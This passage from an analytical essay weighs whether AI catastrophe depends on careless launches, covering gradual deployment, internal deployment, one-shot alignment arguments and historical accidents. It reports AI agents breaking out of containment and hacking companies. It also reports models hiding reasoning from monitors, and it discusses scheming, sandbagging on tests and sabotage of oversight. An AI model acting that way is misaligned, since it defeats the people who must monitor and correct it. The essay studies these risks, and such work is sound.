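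These incentives are strongest for harms of middling size. A lawsuit can't take more from a company than it owns, so beyond that point greater damage costs it nothing extra. Caution also hurts a company commercially. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage when it paused work on its most capable models, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that more careful companies don't lose out. The proposal is sensible, but it implies that the market does not reliably reward caution by itself.

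### Gradual deployment from GPT-2 to 2026

The most developed part of this case is gradual deployment, which lets a developer learn about a system before it can hurt more than a few people. OpenAI (2025) calls this "iterative deployment" and describes it as one of the foundations of its safety framework.

OpenAI tried an early form of gradual deployment with GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It published larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. During those months, OpenAI and outside partners studied how convincing the text was and whether software could detect it.

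GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and many researchers thought at the time that the concern about it was overblown. Its staged release is also a poor test of gradual deployment, because OpenAI was publishing weights and could not have undone any of the steps. The delay only gave people time to study the model. Two outside researchers published their own version of the full model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the original.

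A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and correct problems after release. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it uses automated classifiers and human reviewers to find patterns of abuse, acts against them, and uses what it learns to improve the model's defences. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also provides for assessing risks after release through monitoring and investigations of serious incidents.

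Developers can also use the first stage of a release to protect everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous for general release. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, describes how companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined a project to repair flaws the model had found in important software. Some people doubted that Mythos was so dangerous, but if it was, defenders got a head start. Other first stages have been much shorter. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, mentions a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, when nobody had published the criteria for choosing which organisations got early access.

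By autumn 2026, OpenAI was applying the same idea before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. The company relies on different protections at each stage:

- In research, OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, so it depends mainly on containment. Training takes place without live internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find the gaps.
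- In internal deployment, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports, employees can give the model access to the internet, the company's messages, its code and its infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's own good behaviour, on controls built into the system and on live monitoring.
- In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access, and containment gives less protection still.

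OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, but its own staff and board still run the process. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

OpenAI also wants developers to justify continuing to train a model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that frontier training runs using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, be allowed to continue only after structured safety documents have been produced. Ideally these would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

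The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for developers. They should check training tasks for loopholes and avoid rewarding a model for exploiting them. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they will stop. An automated grader should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since the model might then learn to hide its intentions from the grader. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter, and have a monitoring system that can pause a training run automatically. An outsider could check many of these measures. But the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not how employees or customers use the finished model.

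### What economics adds

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how quickly a society should adopt a technology that could raise productivity in many industries but might also do serious harm. In the model, society learns more about the harm over time, and the best path is gradual adoption that usually starts slowly and then speeds up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because the damage it could do also grows faster.

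An example with invented numbers shows why waiting can be better than adopting a technology immediately. Suppose that full use of a technology would bring $10 billion a year for two years. There is also a 10% chance that it has a flaw that would do $200 billion of damage in the first year of full use, or proportionally less if fewer people use it. If everyone adopts it at once, the expected damage equals the $20 billion of benefits, so the expected gain is zero. If everyone waits a year while researchers find out whether the flaw exists, people adopt the technology only if it is sound, and the expected gain is $9 billion.

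Now suppose researchers can find the flaw only by putting the technology to use. They would then learn nothing by waiting a year. A trial with 5% of users would do much better. In the first year it would bring $0.5 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected damage, and full adoption would follow if no flaw appeared. The expected gain over both years is $8.5 billion.

Gans's reply to Acemoglu and Lensman centres on this difference. Gans argues that the case for delay depends on how people learn about the harms. If they learn mostly from real use, it generally makes sense to adopt AI sooner so that problems come to light, especially if people can later withdraw it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes that a pause is worthwhile only if people can learn about the harms during it, unless they are very worried about them.

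Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports gradual deployment but gives little reason to expect companies to choose it on their own. In the model, when other people bear some of the damage, companies don't adopt the technology at the best pace for society. Applying the same rule to every industry helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best policy might be a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular industries.

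### What a small first stage can reveal

The trial in the example was so valuable because it was certain to expose the flaw, but a real trial may be far too small to do that. If an AI service causes a certain harm once in every 10 million sessions, the harm appears about once every 10 days at 1 million sessions a day, and about 10 times a day at 100 million.

The formula for the chance of at least one mistaken developer works here too, with sessions in place of developers. For a stage that lasts 30 days, it gives the following chances of seeing the harm at all:

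| Sessions a day | Harm once in 10,000 sessions | Once in 10 million | Once in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 1 million | nearly 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 100 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 26% |

The smallest stage should reveal about 30 cases of the most frequent harm. If that harm is a deleted file, the developer learns about it after little damage and can fix it before millions of people lose their work. Gradual deployment works best on faults of this kind, which are probably most of the faults that an AI product will ever have.

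The harm that occurs once in 10 million sessions will probably not appear at the same stage. The developer may then widen access to 100 million sessions a day, and the harm will probably appear within hours. If each case is a modest financial loss, that is tolerable. If the first case kills 50,000 people, the small stage has delayed the catastrophe without making it less likely. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs less than once in 10 million sessions, a developer would need about 30 million sessions without a case. That would take about eight years at the smallest stage.

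The formula also assumes that harm occurs at random. But attackers search for weaknesses, and once an attacker publishes a working method, a rare harm can quickly become common. Other harms depend on the number of users, as with the chatbot that sends a million people to Central Park, so a small trial will not reveal them.

Supporters of gradual deployment can reasonably reply that major accidents usually have smaller precursors. In the power grid scenario, the blackout happened only when a cold spell came, but the disabled safety checks would have shown up in the logs of even three customers. Gradual deployment can therefore give some protection against a rare disaster if it has a frequent early symptom and somebody is looking for that symptom.

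### The conditions the method needs

Gradual deployment can keep the risk small only if someone can see the harm. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says its models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, so the company wants the first of its proposed capability limits to depend on how well people can monitor a model.

The harm must also be reversible, or at least slow enough for people to interrupt. OpenAI's new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports, but someone has to give the order first. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company's target in August was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, then give staff up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. That is quick for people, but an agent can do a lot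 in an hour. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists immediate or irreversible harm among OpenAI's criteria for deciding which abilities need special attention. Under the framework, models with the most dangerous abilities need safeguards even during development.

Each new model should be only a little more capable than the last, so that experience with the old one remains a useful guide. It is hard to tell whether a step is that small. Anthropic described Mythos as a significant leap in hacking ability, while Ball thought it was about on trend for its size and the computing power behind it. OpenAI proposes measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But its chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement that comes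 from letting a model reason step by step.

Finally, the developer has to be willing to stop, and OpenAI has shown some willingness. In August 2026 it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, which Help Net Security reports caused significant costs and delays to its research. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. However, The Decoder notes that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as this doesn't increase the overall risk. A rival's release could also lead a company that paused alone to resume.

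### Whether small failures teach caution

OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed security failures. This fits another argument for optimism, which is that if AI systems fail in minor ways first, people should become more careful before the systems can do enormous harm. An expensive delay is hard to justify while the danger is hypothetical, but a small failure makes the danger obvious to managers, customers and politicians while there is still time to act.

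OpenAI says the break-in at Hugging Face showed the company why containment alone was not enough. Afterwards, OpenAI cut training off from the internet, extended its monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools, and strengthened its requirements at each stage. It also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards, though ITPro attributes the agreement partly to political pressure.

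But people can also read a small failure as proof of safety, much as the chief executive in Hendrycks and colleagues' story read each launch without a disaster. A run of small failures gives less reassurance than it seems to. Suppose that one failure in a hundred turns into a catastrophe. The chance that ten failures in a row all stay small is still about 90%, so a company could easily go through ten of them without noticing any difference between this situation and perfect safety. California's attorney general counts 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control. If each had carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, there would still have been a 45% chance of getting through all 80 without one. (The 1% is invented, and the true figure may be far lower.)

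If a failure stayed small because a safeguard stopped the system as planned, that is evidence of safety. If the system happened to pursue something harmless, or ran out of time, the failure was a near miss, and the developer should treat it almost as seriously as the accident it could have become. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if they have complete records, so OpenAI's proposal for logs that nobody can alter may be more important than it looks.

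Developers also have to learn the lessons of a gradual release in time. In October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, warned that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. It added that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. A gradual release to customers starts too late to catch those risks.

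## The case that the danger does not depend on a careless launch

Some critics think that people who blame careless launches and people who trust gradual deployment are both wrong to focus mainly on the moment when a model reaches outsiders. Some of these critics expect the worst harm to come from models that no customer has ever used. Others believe that a careful developer would fail too, and three philosophers have argued that safety measures could make the eventual disaster bigger.

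### Harm before release

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI evaluator Apollo Research, wrote that external deployment was "just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a smart misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, to do harm as early as training or internal tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training instead of just before launch.

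Apollo had published the longer argument in April 2025, in a study of internal deployment by Stix and colleagues. They argue first that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company than one it sells. Each model then helps to build a more capable successor, which takes over more of the research. A company that is ahead also has a reason to keep its best model to itself, because a public release would help its rivals. Stix and colleagues found only a few examples of models kept internal for long, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI used for six months before releasing it.

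A model that does research needs wide access, and it may eventually be able to edit the software that trains or monitors its successors. Engineers usually review such changes, but models may one day write code faster than anyone can read it.

The main fear is that a model will covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call scheming. A model could acquire such a goal because its developers mistakenly rewarded the wrong behaviour, or because what it learned in training doesn't carry over to real work. Some researchers also expect almost any long and difficult project to give a model reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help it finish. A scheming model might deliberately do badly on a test of weapons knowledge so that its developers see no need for restrictions, or sabotage the research that would expose it.

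Stix and colleagues also worry that a few executives with sole access to such a model might gain enough power to threaten democratic government before anyone outside noticed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that decisions about internal use today shape the systems that the public gets later.

Much of this was speculation in 2025, as Stix and colleagues admitted, because companies published very little about how they used their own models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had better information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited step-by-step reasoning. It concluded that a group of agents could plausibly start running on their own on a small scale, without any person's knowledge or permission, but that they lacked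 the means to make such an operation very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The evidence is weaker because the companies took part voluntarily. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't consider important to its conclusions.

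If harm can begin inside the company, concern should start before the launch date, but carelessness may still be the cause. A company that lets a poorly tested model work on the company's code has put it into use without enough care, even if it makes no announcement. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in September 2026 that internal models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some recent incidents. OpenAI has said that it intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on its public versions when they hacked three companies.

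The remedies Stix and colleagues propose are also forms of care, applied sooner. They want developers to test for scheming before internal use, restrict who may use a model and for what, set up a board to oversee these decisions, and tell the relevant government agencies what the model can do. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* makes a similar point by comparison with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict precautions apply long before anyone uses the results.

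### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models to the public. The sources described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with the danger.

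The article names none of its two dozen or more sources. That many sources are decent evidence of a serious argument inside the companies, but much weaker evidence about the models themselves, since outsiders can't check the tests or find out how many colleagues disagree.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety requirements. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. It also said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company denied that there was a problem in the replies Mills quotes.

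Keeping the best models inside the company would prevent criminals from opening an account and rule out a botched public launch. But it would do nothing to prevent theft or to stop a model from misbehaving while it writes the company's code. Mills mentions a compromise in which companies sell products for science or business that draw on a model without giving customers its full abilities. That would also leave the internal risks unchanged.

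### Getting it right the first time

Applying safeguards earlier helps only if the safeguards work. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring would help but not solve the underlying problem, because it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than you.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this idea furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes their central claim, which covers any company or group anywhere that builds one with anything like current techniques. A careful developer gets no exemption. With some help from Adler's review of the book, the argument can be set out in four premises:

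1. If a superintelligence tried to kill everyone, it would succeed.
2. Current techniques don't reliably give an AI the goals that its developers want.
3. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must also work on a system strong enough to do it.
4. If the methods fail at that point, nobody gets a second chance.

The developer therefore has one attempt, under conditions it has never been able to test. Adler gives the example of a misaligned system that escapes from its developer's computers and spreads across the internet like a virus, after which nobody can unplug it. As *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains, the argument works even if AI improves smoothly, because developers must still carry their methods over from systems whose failures they can study to one whose failure would kill them.

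In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) illustrates the problem using failures by people who were trying hard. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates from Earth. In 1982, after six years of operation, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so NASA could not send one to fix the mistake. An AI developer could similarly lose its monitoring system if the model can interfere with that system.

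NASA lost contact with another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was supposed to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapour had leaked and built up over 11 months in space, where the probe was weightless in a way no test on Earth could fully reproduce. France's Maginot Line shows that experience can mislead too. The French designed these fortifications around the lessons of the First World War, and in 1940 Germany invaded through a forest that the line did not cover.

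These cases show that careful people can fail at something they get to try only once, but they don't show how often. Viking 1 had worked for years before it failed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Germany also had only one chance in 1940, and its plan succeeded.

Critics question each of the earlier premises. An article in Lawfare says the book can't settle how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say the book offers too little evidence.

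The third premise has attracted the most useful debate. Several AI researchers quoted in the discussion below Yudkowsky's post expect developers to learn a lot before the decisive attempt. Paul Christiano thinks they can get good feedback from ordinary experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied any of this. They argue that what matters is whether developers learn enough, and that France lost its next war despite having learned a good deal from the previous one.

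The disagreement is then about how well methods developed on weaker systems will work on stronger ones. Optimists can compare training to animal breeding. Selecting dogs for friendliness produces friendly dogs, and careful selection might keep AI systems cooperative even when they are far more capable than humans. Developers might also get weaker AI systems to do much of the safety research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might let developers spot a dangerous plan early enough to study the failure before it becomes fatal.

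The fourth premise is hard to dispute if the first is true, and together they explain why success with weaker systems can't guarantee safety. But a method that nobody can test in advance may still work. To conclude that a careful developer would probably fail, one also has to believe that methods developed on weaker systems will carry over badly to a superintelligence, and nobody has measured this. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a careful developer would choose not to build a superintelligence.

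### Whether safety measures could make the disaster bigger

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. They think that safety measures for AI may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

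- A safety failure will certainly occur, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

If the premises are true, we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion absurd to say which premise is false.

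An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose that a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and that the toll rises by 10% a year as AI becomes more powerful. There is at most one failure a year, and better safety measures make it less likely. The expected number of deaths is:

| Chance of a failure each year | First failure only, danger never ends | First failure only, danger lasts ten years | All failures over ten years |
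|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11,000 | 11,000 | 80,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 9,600 | 16,000 |
| 1% | No limit | 1,500 | 1,600 |

If the danger never ends, the philosophers are right. Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 10% makes the expected first failure nine times as deadly, although the death toll cannot grow with "no limit" because the world's population is finite. But the danger might end because developers solve the problem or governments stop them. If it lasts only ten years, the same cut gives people a 35% chance of avoiding failure altogether, and a cut to 1% prevents most of the expected deaths.

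Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve quickly enough to avoid failure. Every safeguard depends at some point on people or devices that can fail, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires very fine control, while a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting almost at random. Even if AI improved safeguards as fast as it increased dangers, chance would sometimes put the dangers ahead, and a later lapse would do more harm. These are good reasons to think that no safeguard is perfect, but they make failure certain only if people keep taking the risk indefinitely.

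Another objection is that a later failure need not be worse, because people could limit the damage, as a net would catch the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that containing a disaster is usually harder than causing one, and that nobody can undo a death. They add that efforts to limit damage may also delay failures or spread them out, and that the later failures will do more harm than was avoided earlier. But they make an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also let the climber slow herself as she falls. These could be worth having even if she climbs higher. An AI safeguard that both prevents and contains failures might be an exception for the same reason.

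It may also be a mistake to judge a safety measure by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be much bigger. They reply that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and that an early one might frighten people into preventing them. They add that safety measures might attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner, but accept that such cases are complicated.

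People might also learn from a serious failure. The philosophers respond that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every later climb too. That would be true if each climb began on the ground, but AI developers keep most of their progress after a failure. The last column of the table assumes that they continue at the same pace whatever happens, and under that assumption better safety always saves lives. The argument against safety is therefore strongest if the first failure stops or seriously slows AI development.

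Anyone who wants that result could slow development directly, without waiting for 10,000 people to die. A reader on LessWrong objected that the central safety measure in the debate is a pause or a halt, which is nothing like the chalk. A pause keeps the climber where she is. The paper is more persuasive as a warning about safety work that mainly makes companies comfortable deploying more powerful systems. Its authors say they don't object to ordinary efforts to limit harm that don't speed up development.

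### Too little care, or no amount of care

It is unclear whether more care would have prevented the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI had turned safeguards off, which suggests too little care, but Gioino also reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Developers could investigate by rerunning the same tests in stronger containment with every safeguard on. If the break-ins stopped, the original precautions were probably inadequate. If the agents kept getting out even after the developer had added every protection it could think of, that would support the view that care is not enough for such a model.

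It would also help to know whether precautions keep working as models improve. A developer could write down how often it expects a safeguard to fail on its next model, apply the safeguard unchanged, and publish the result. Accurate predictions over several generations would support the view that methods carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if even the most careful developers spent more on safety each year and were still surprised more often. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026, which could show whether unauthorised agents had become harder to stop despite the new controls.

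Some commonly cited evidence is much less informative. Failures at careless companies can't show that care is useless, because nobody there tried it, nor can a long run of safe but weak models show that the same methods will control a superintelligence. If a system could prevent any second attempt, the only complete test would be the first attempt, so developers would have to decide whether to build it based on how well they had predicted the behaviour of earlier models.

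## What accidents with other powerful technologies show

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a similar decision. They could not rehearse the disaster some of them feared, so they had to rely on what they already knew. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks their history may be useful to people developing AI. People worried about careless launches tend to cite Challenger and Chernobyl, while optimists point to airlines. Most of these cases support either side less clearly when examined in detail.

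### Trinity and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

On 16 July 1945, the American Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in what was called the Trinity test. The physicist Edward Teller had earlier wondered whether the heat of such a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that fusion released enough energy to ignite the surrounding air, it would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

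Such a fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a report for Los Alamos National Laboratory, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated that the losses always exceed the gains. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made the danger look worse. The safety margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those then planned could have produced such temperatures. They still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

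Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this caveat with one that OpenAI published when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of this but that more research was needed. Häggström finds the resemblance eerie. He argues that in both cases the people in charge went ahead without settling whether it was safe.

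His chronology is wrong, though. The report dates from August 1946, so nobody could have ignored its last sentence before Trinity. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, went further and claimed that physicists did the reassuring calculations only after the test. That also seems wrong, since Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report on the subject in 1943. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said of the idea that the atmosphere could catch fire that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", in an interview that Nautilus quotes. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the story survived because Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, never saw the calculations and later talked about his fears. Enrico Fermi did offer bets on the atmosphere catching fire, but Bethe said he was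 trying to relieve the tension.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders says he could imagine accepting the decision to go ahead with the Trinity test, given overwhelming evidence that it was safe. The physicists argued from known laws and deliberately pessimistic assumptions, while OpenAI relied on experiments with GPT-4, a model whose limits nobody could calculate. Outside testers had only early versions, which they could not train further. However, the outcome feared from GPT-4 was much less final, because a model that copied itself would still have had to do something terrible afterwards, and people would have had some chance to stop it.

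How much risk would have been acceptable is a separate question. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a figure of three in a million in connection with Los Alamos. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that means roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Häggström calculates that a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would mean 8,000 expected deaths, though he distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He is more confident that small risks add up over many launches. If each launch carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 launches.

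Physicists have since shown that neither the air nor the oceans can burn in this way. People's survival of the Trinity test is much weaker evidence of this, because nobody would be left to record the test if it had gone wrong. The test did, however, spread fallout over ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning. A 2010 study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that radiation in some public places had reached about 10,000 times the level now allowed.

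### Castle Bravo and the wrong model of fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners had expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it was 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the designers had not realised how much the lithium fuel would add to the explosion. The lesson usually drawn is that scientists miscalculated a bomb's power and poisoned people living nearby.

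An official history, Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), disputes this. It found that 15 megatons was within the upper limit that the designers had sent, 11 days before the test, to the scientists running it. (Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, puts the maximum prediction at only 6 megatons.) Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that Bravo would have contaminated the islands even at its expected yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of roughly similar height and shape.

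In their view, the planners' real mistake was misjudging where the fallout would go. An earlier hydrogen bomb test, codenamed Mike, had gone reassuringly well in 1952. Scientists could account for only about 5% of its radioactive debris, and many concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would become less dangerous before it came down. The planners of Bravo didn't rely completely on this theory. They doubled the period in which they expected dangerous fallout from 6 hours to 12, allowed for smaller particles and widened the danger zone. These were sensible safety margins, but they rested on the wrong assumption that the fallout would come from a column of debris 15 miles wide. The actual cloud spread to about 100 miles and dropped much larger particles, which fell quickly.

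Harold Plank, who had watched the Mike cloud from an aircraft, had already reported in July 1953 that fallout might have come down from its upper part. The planners considered this mostly academic because they expected such debris to take more than 12 hours to reach the ground.

They also had reasons to hurry. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1953 that an aircraft could carry, and Washington wanted one as soon as possible. Tight budgets and the success of the earlier Mike test led to a policy of avoiding evacuations of the nearby islands. Dropping the bomb from an aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, but the scientists would have lost many of their measurements.

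According to *The Bravo Accident*, the forecast on the day suggested debris would take 12 to 15 hours to reach the nearest inhabited atolls, and General Percy Clarkson confirmed the order to fire. Potentially lethal fallout began reaching the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll within five hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and the military had to evacuate three atolls. Fallout also hit the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

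The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission blamed a shift in the wind. The weather officers objected that the wind had been within the normal error of the forecast, and Kunkle and Ristvet agree. Every later test at Bikini in that series added to the contamination of Rongelap. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not agree to stop testing in the atmosphere until 1963.

Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, and they relied mainly on the military's own records, which is a reason for caution where they defend the planners' handling of the yield. Their explanation of the fallout is more credible because it makes hardly anyone look good. It is also more worrying for AI, because a developer could likewise see a model behave well, misunderstand why, and base its precautions for the next model on that mistake.

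### The Cutter polio vaccine

Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by killing the virus with formaldehyde. A 1954 trial in which more than 400,000 children received the vaccine found it safe and effective. The US government licensed it on 12 April 1955, the day the results came out. Within days, some children who had received vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, were paralysed because their doses contained live virus.

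The paediatrician Paul Offit tells the story in *The Cutter Incident* (2005). During the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory had all tested each batch, but after licensing the government relied mainly on the companies' own test records. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had injected monkeys with samples of Cutter's vaccine, and some had become paralysed. She told her superiors, but the committee that recommended the licence never heard about it.

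Cutter's own tests missed the problem partly because they covered so little of each batch. Suppose that one dose in a thousand contains live virus and a company tests 60 doses. It has about a 6% chance of finding any virus, yet a batch of 100,000 doses would contain 100 infectious ones. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Offit counts 164 people paralysed and 10 killed by the accident. Most of those paralysed were unvaccinated people who had caught the virus from vaccinated children. Cutter withdrew its vaccine 15 days after licensing. The government soon suspended the whole vaccination programme to check the other manufacturers, then introduced stricter tests and set up a larger regulator. Hundreds of millions of doses followed without another such accident.

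A jury later found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to compensate the victims. If the jury was right, most of the carelessness was in the system around Cutter, which had dropped checks that the trial had shown to be practical. The trial vaccine and the vaccine on sale also had the same name but were made in different factories. An AI company can make a similar mistake by testing one version of a model and launching another.

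### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but they worked poorly in the cold.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had feared exactly this. The evening before, they advised NASA not to launch below 12°C, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument.

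Part of the trouble was that the two groups looked only at flights on which the O-rings had been damaged, and these showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The commission added the flights without damage and found an obvious pattern. The rings were damaged on all four flights with a joint temperature of 17°C or less, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

An organisation can rush even when it has no rival. Hendrycks and colleagues present Challenger as an accident that happened under little competitive pressure. The commission that investigated it did find pressure, but it came from NASA's own promises, which included a plan to fly 24 missions a year.

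The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for years and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to stay on schedule. The original design allowed no damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared on an early flight, engineers analysed it, concluded that there was still enough margin and accepted the risk. They then expected similar damage on later flights. When the damage was somewhat worse, they analysed it again and slightly widened their definition of what was acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to treat as normal what it would once have considered a warning. By January 1986 the engineers felt that they had to prove the launch unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe.

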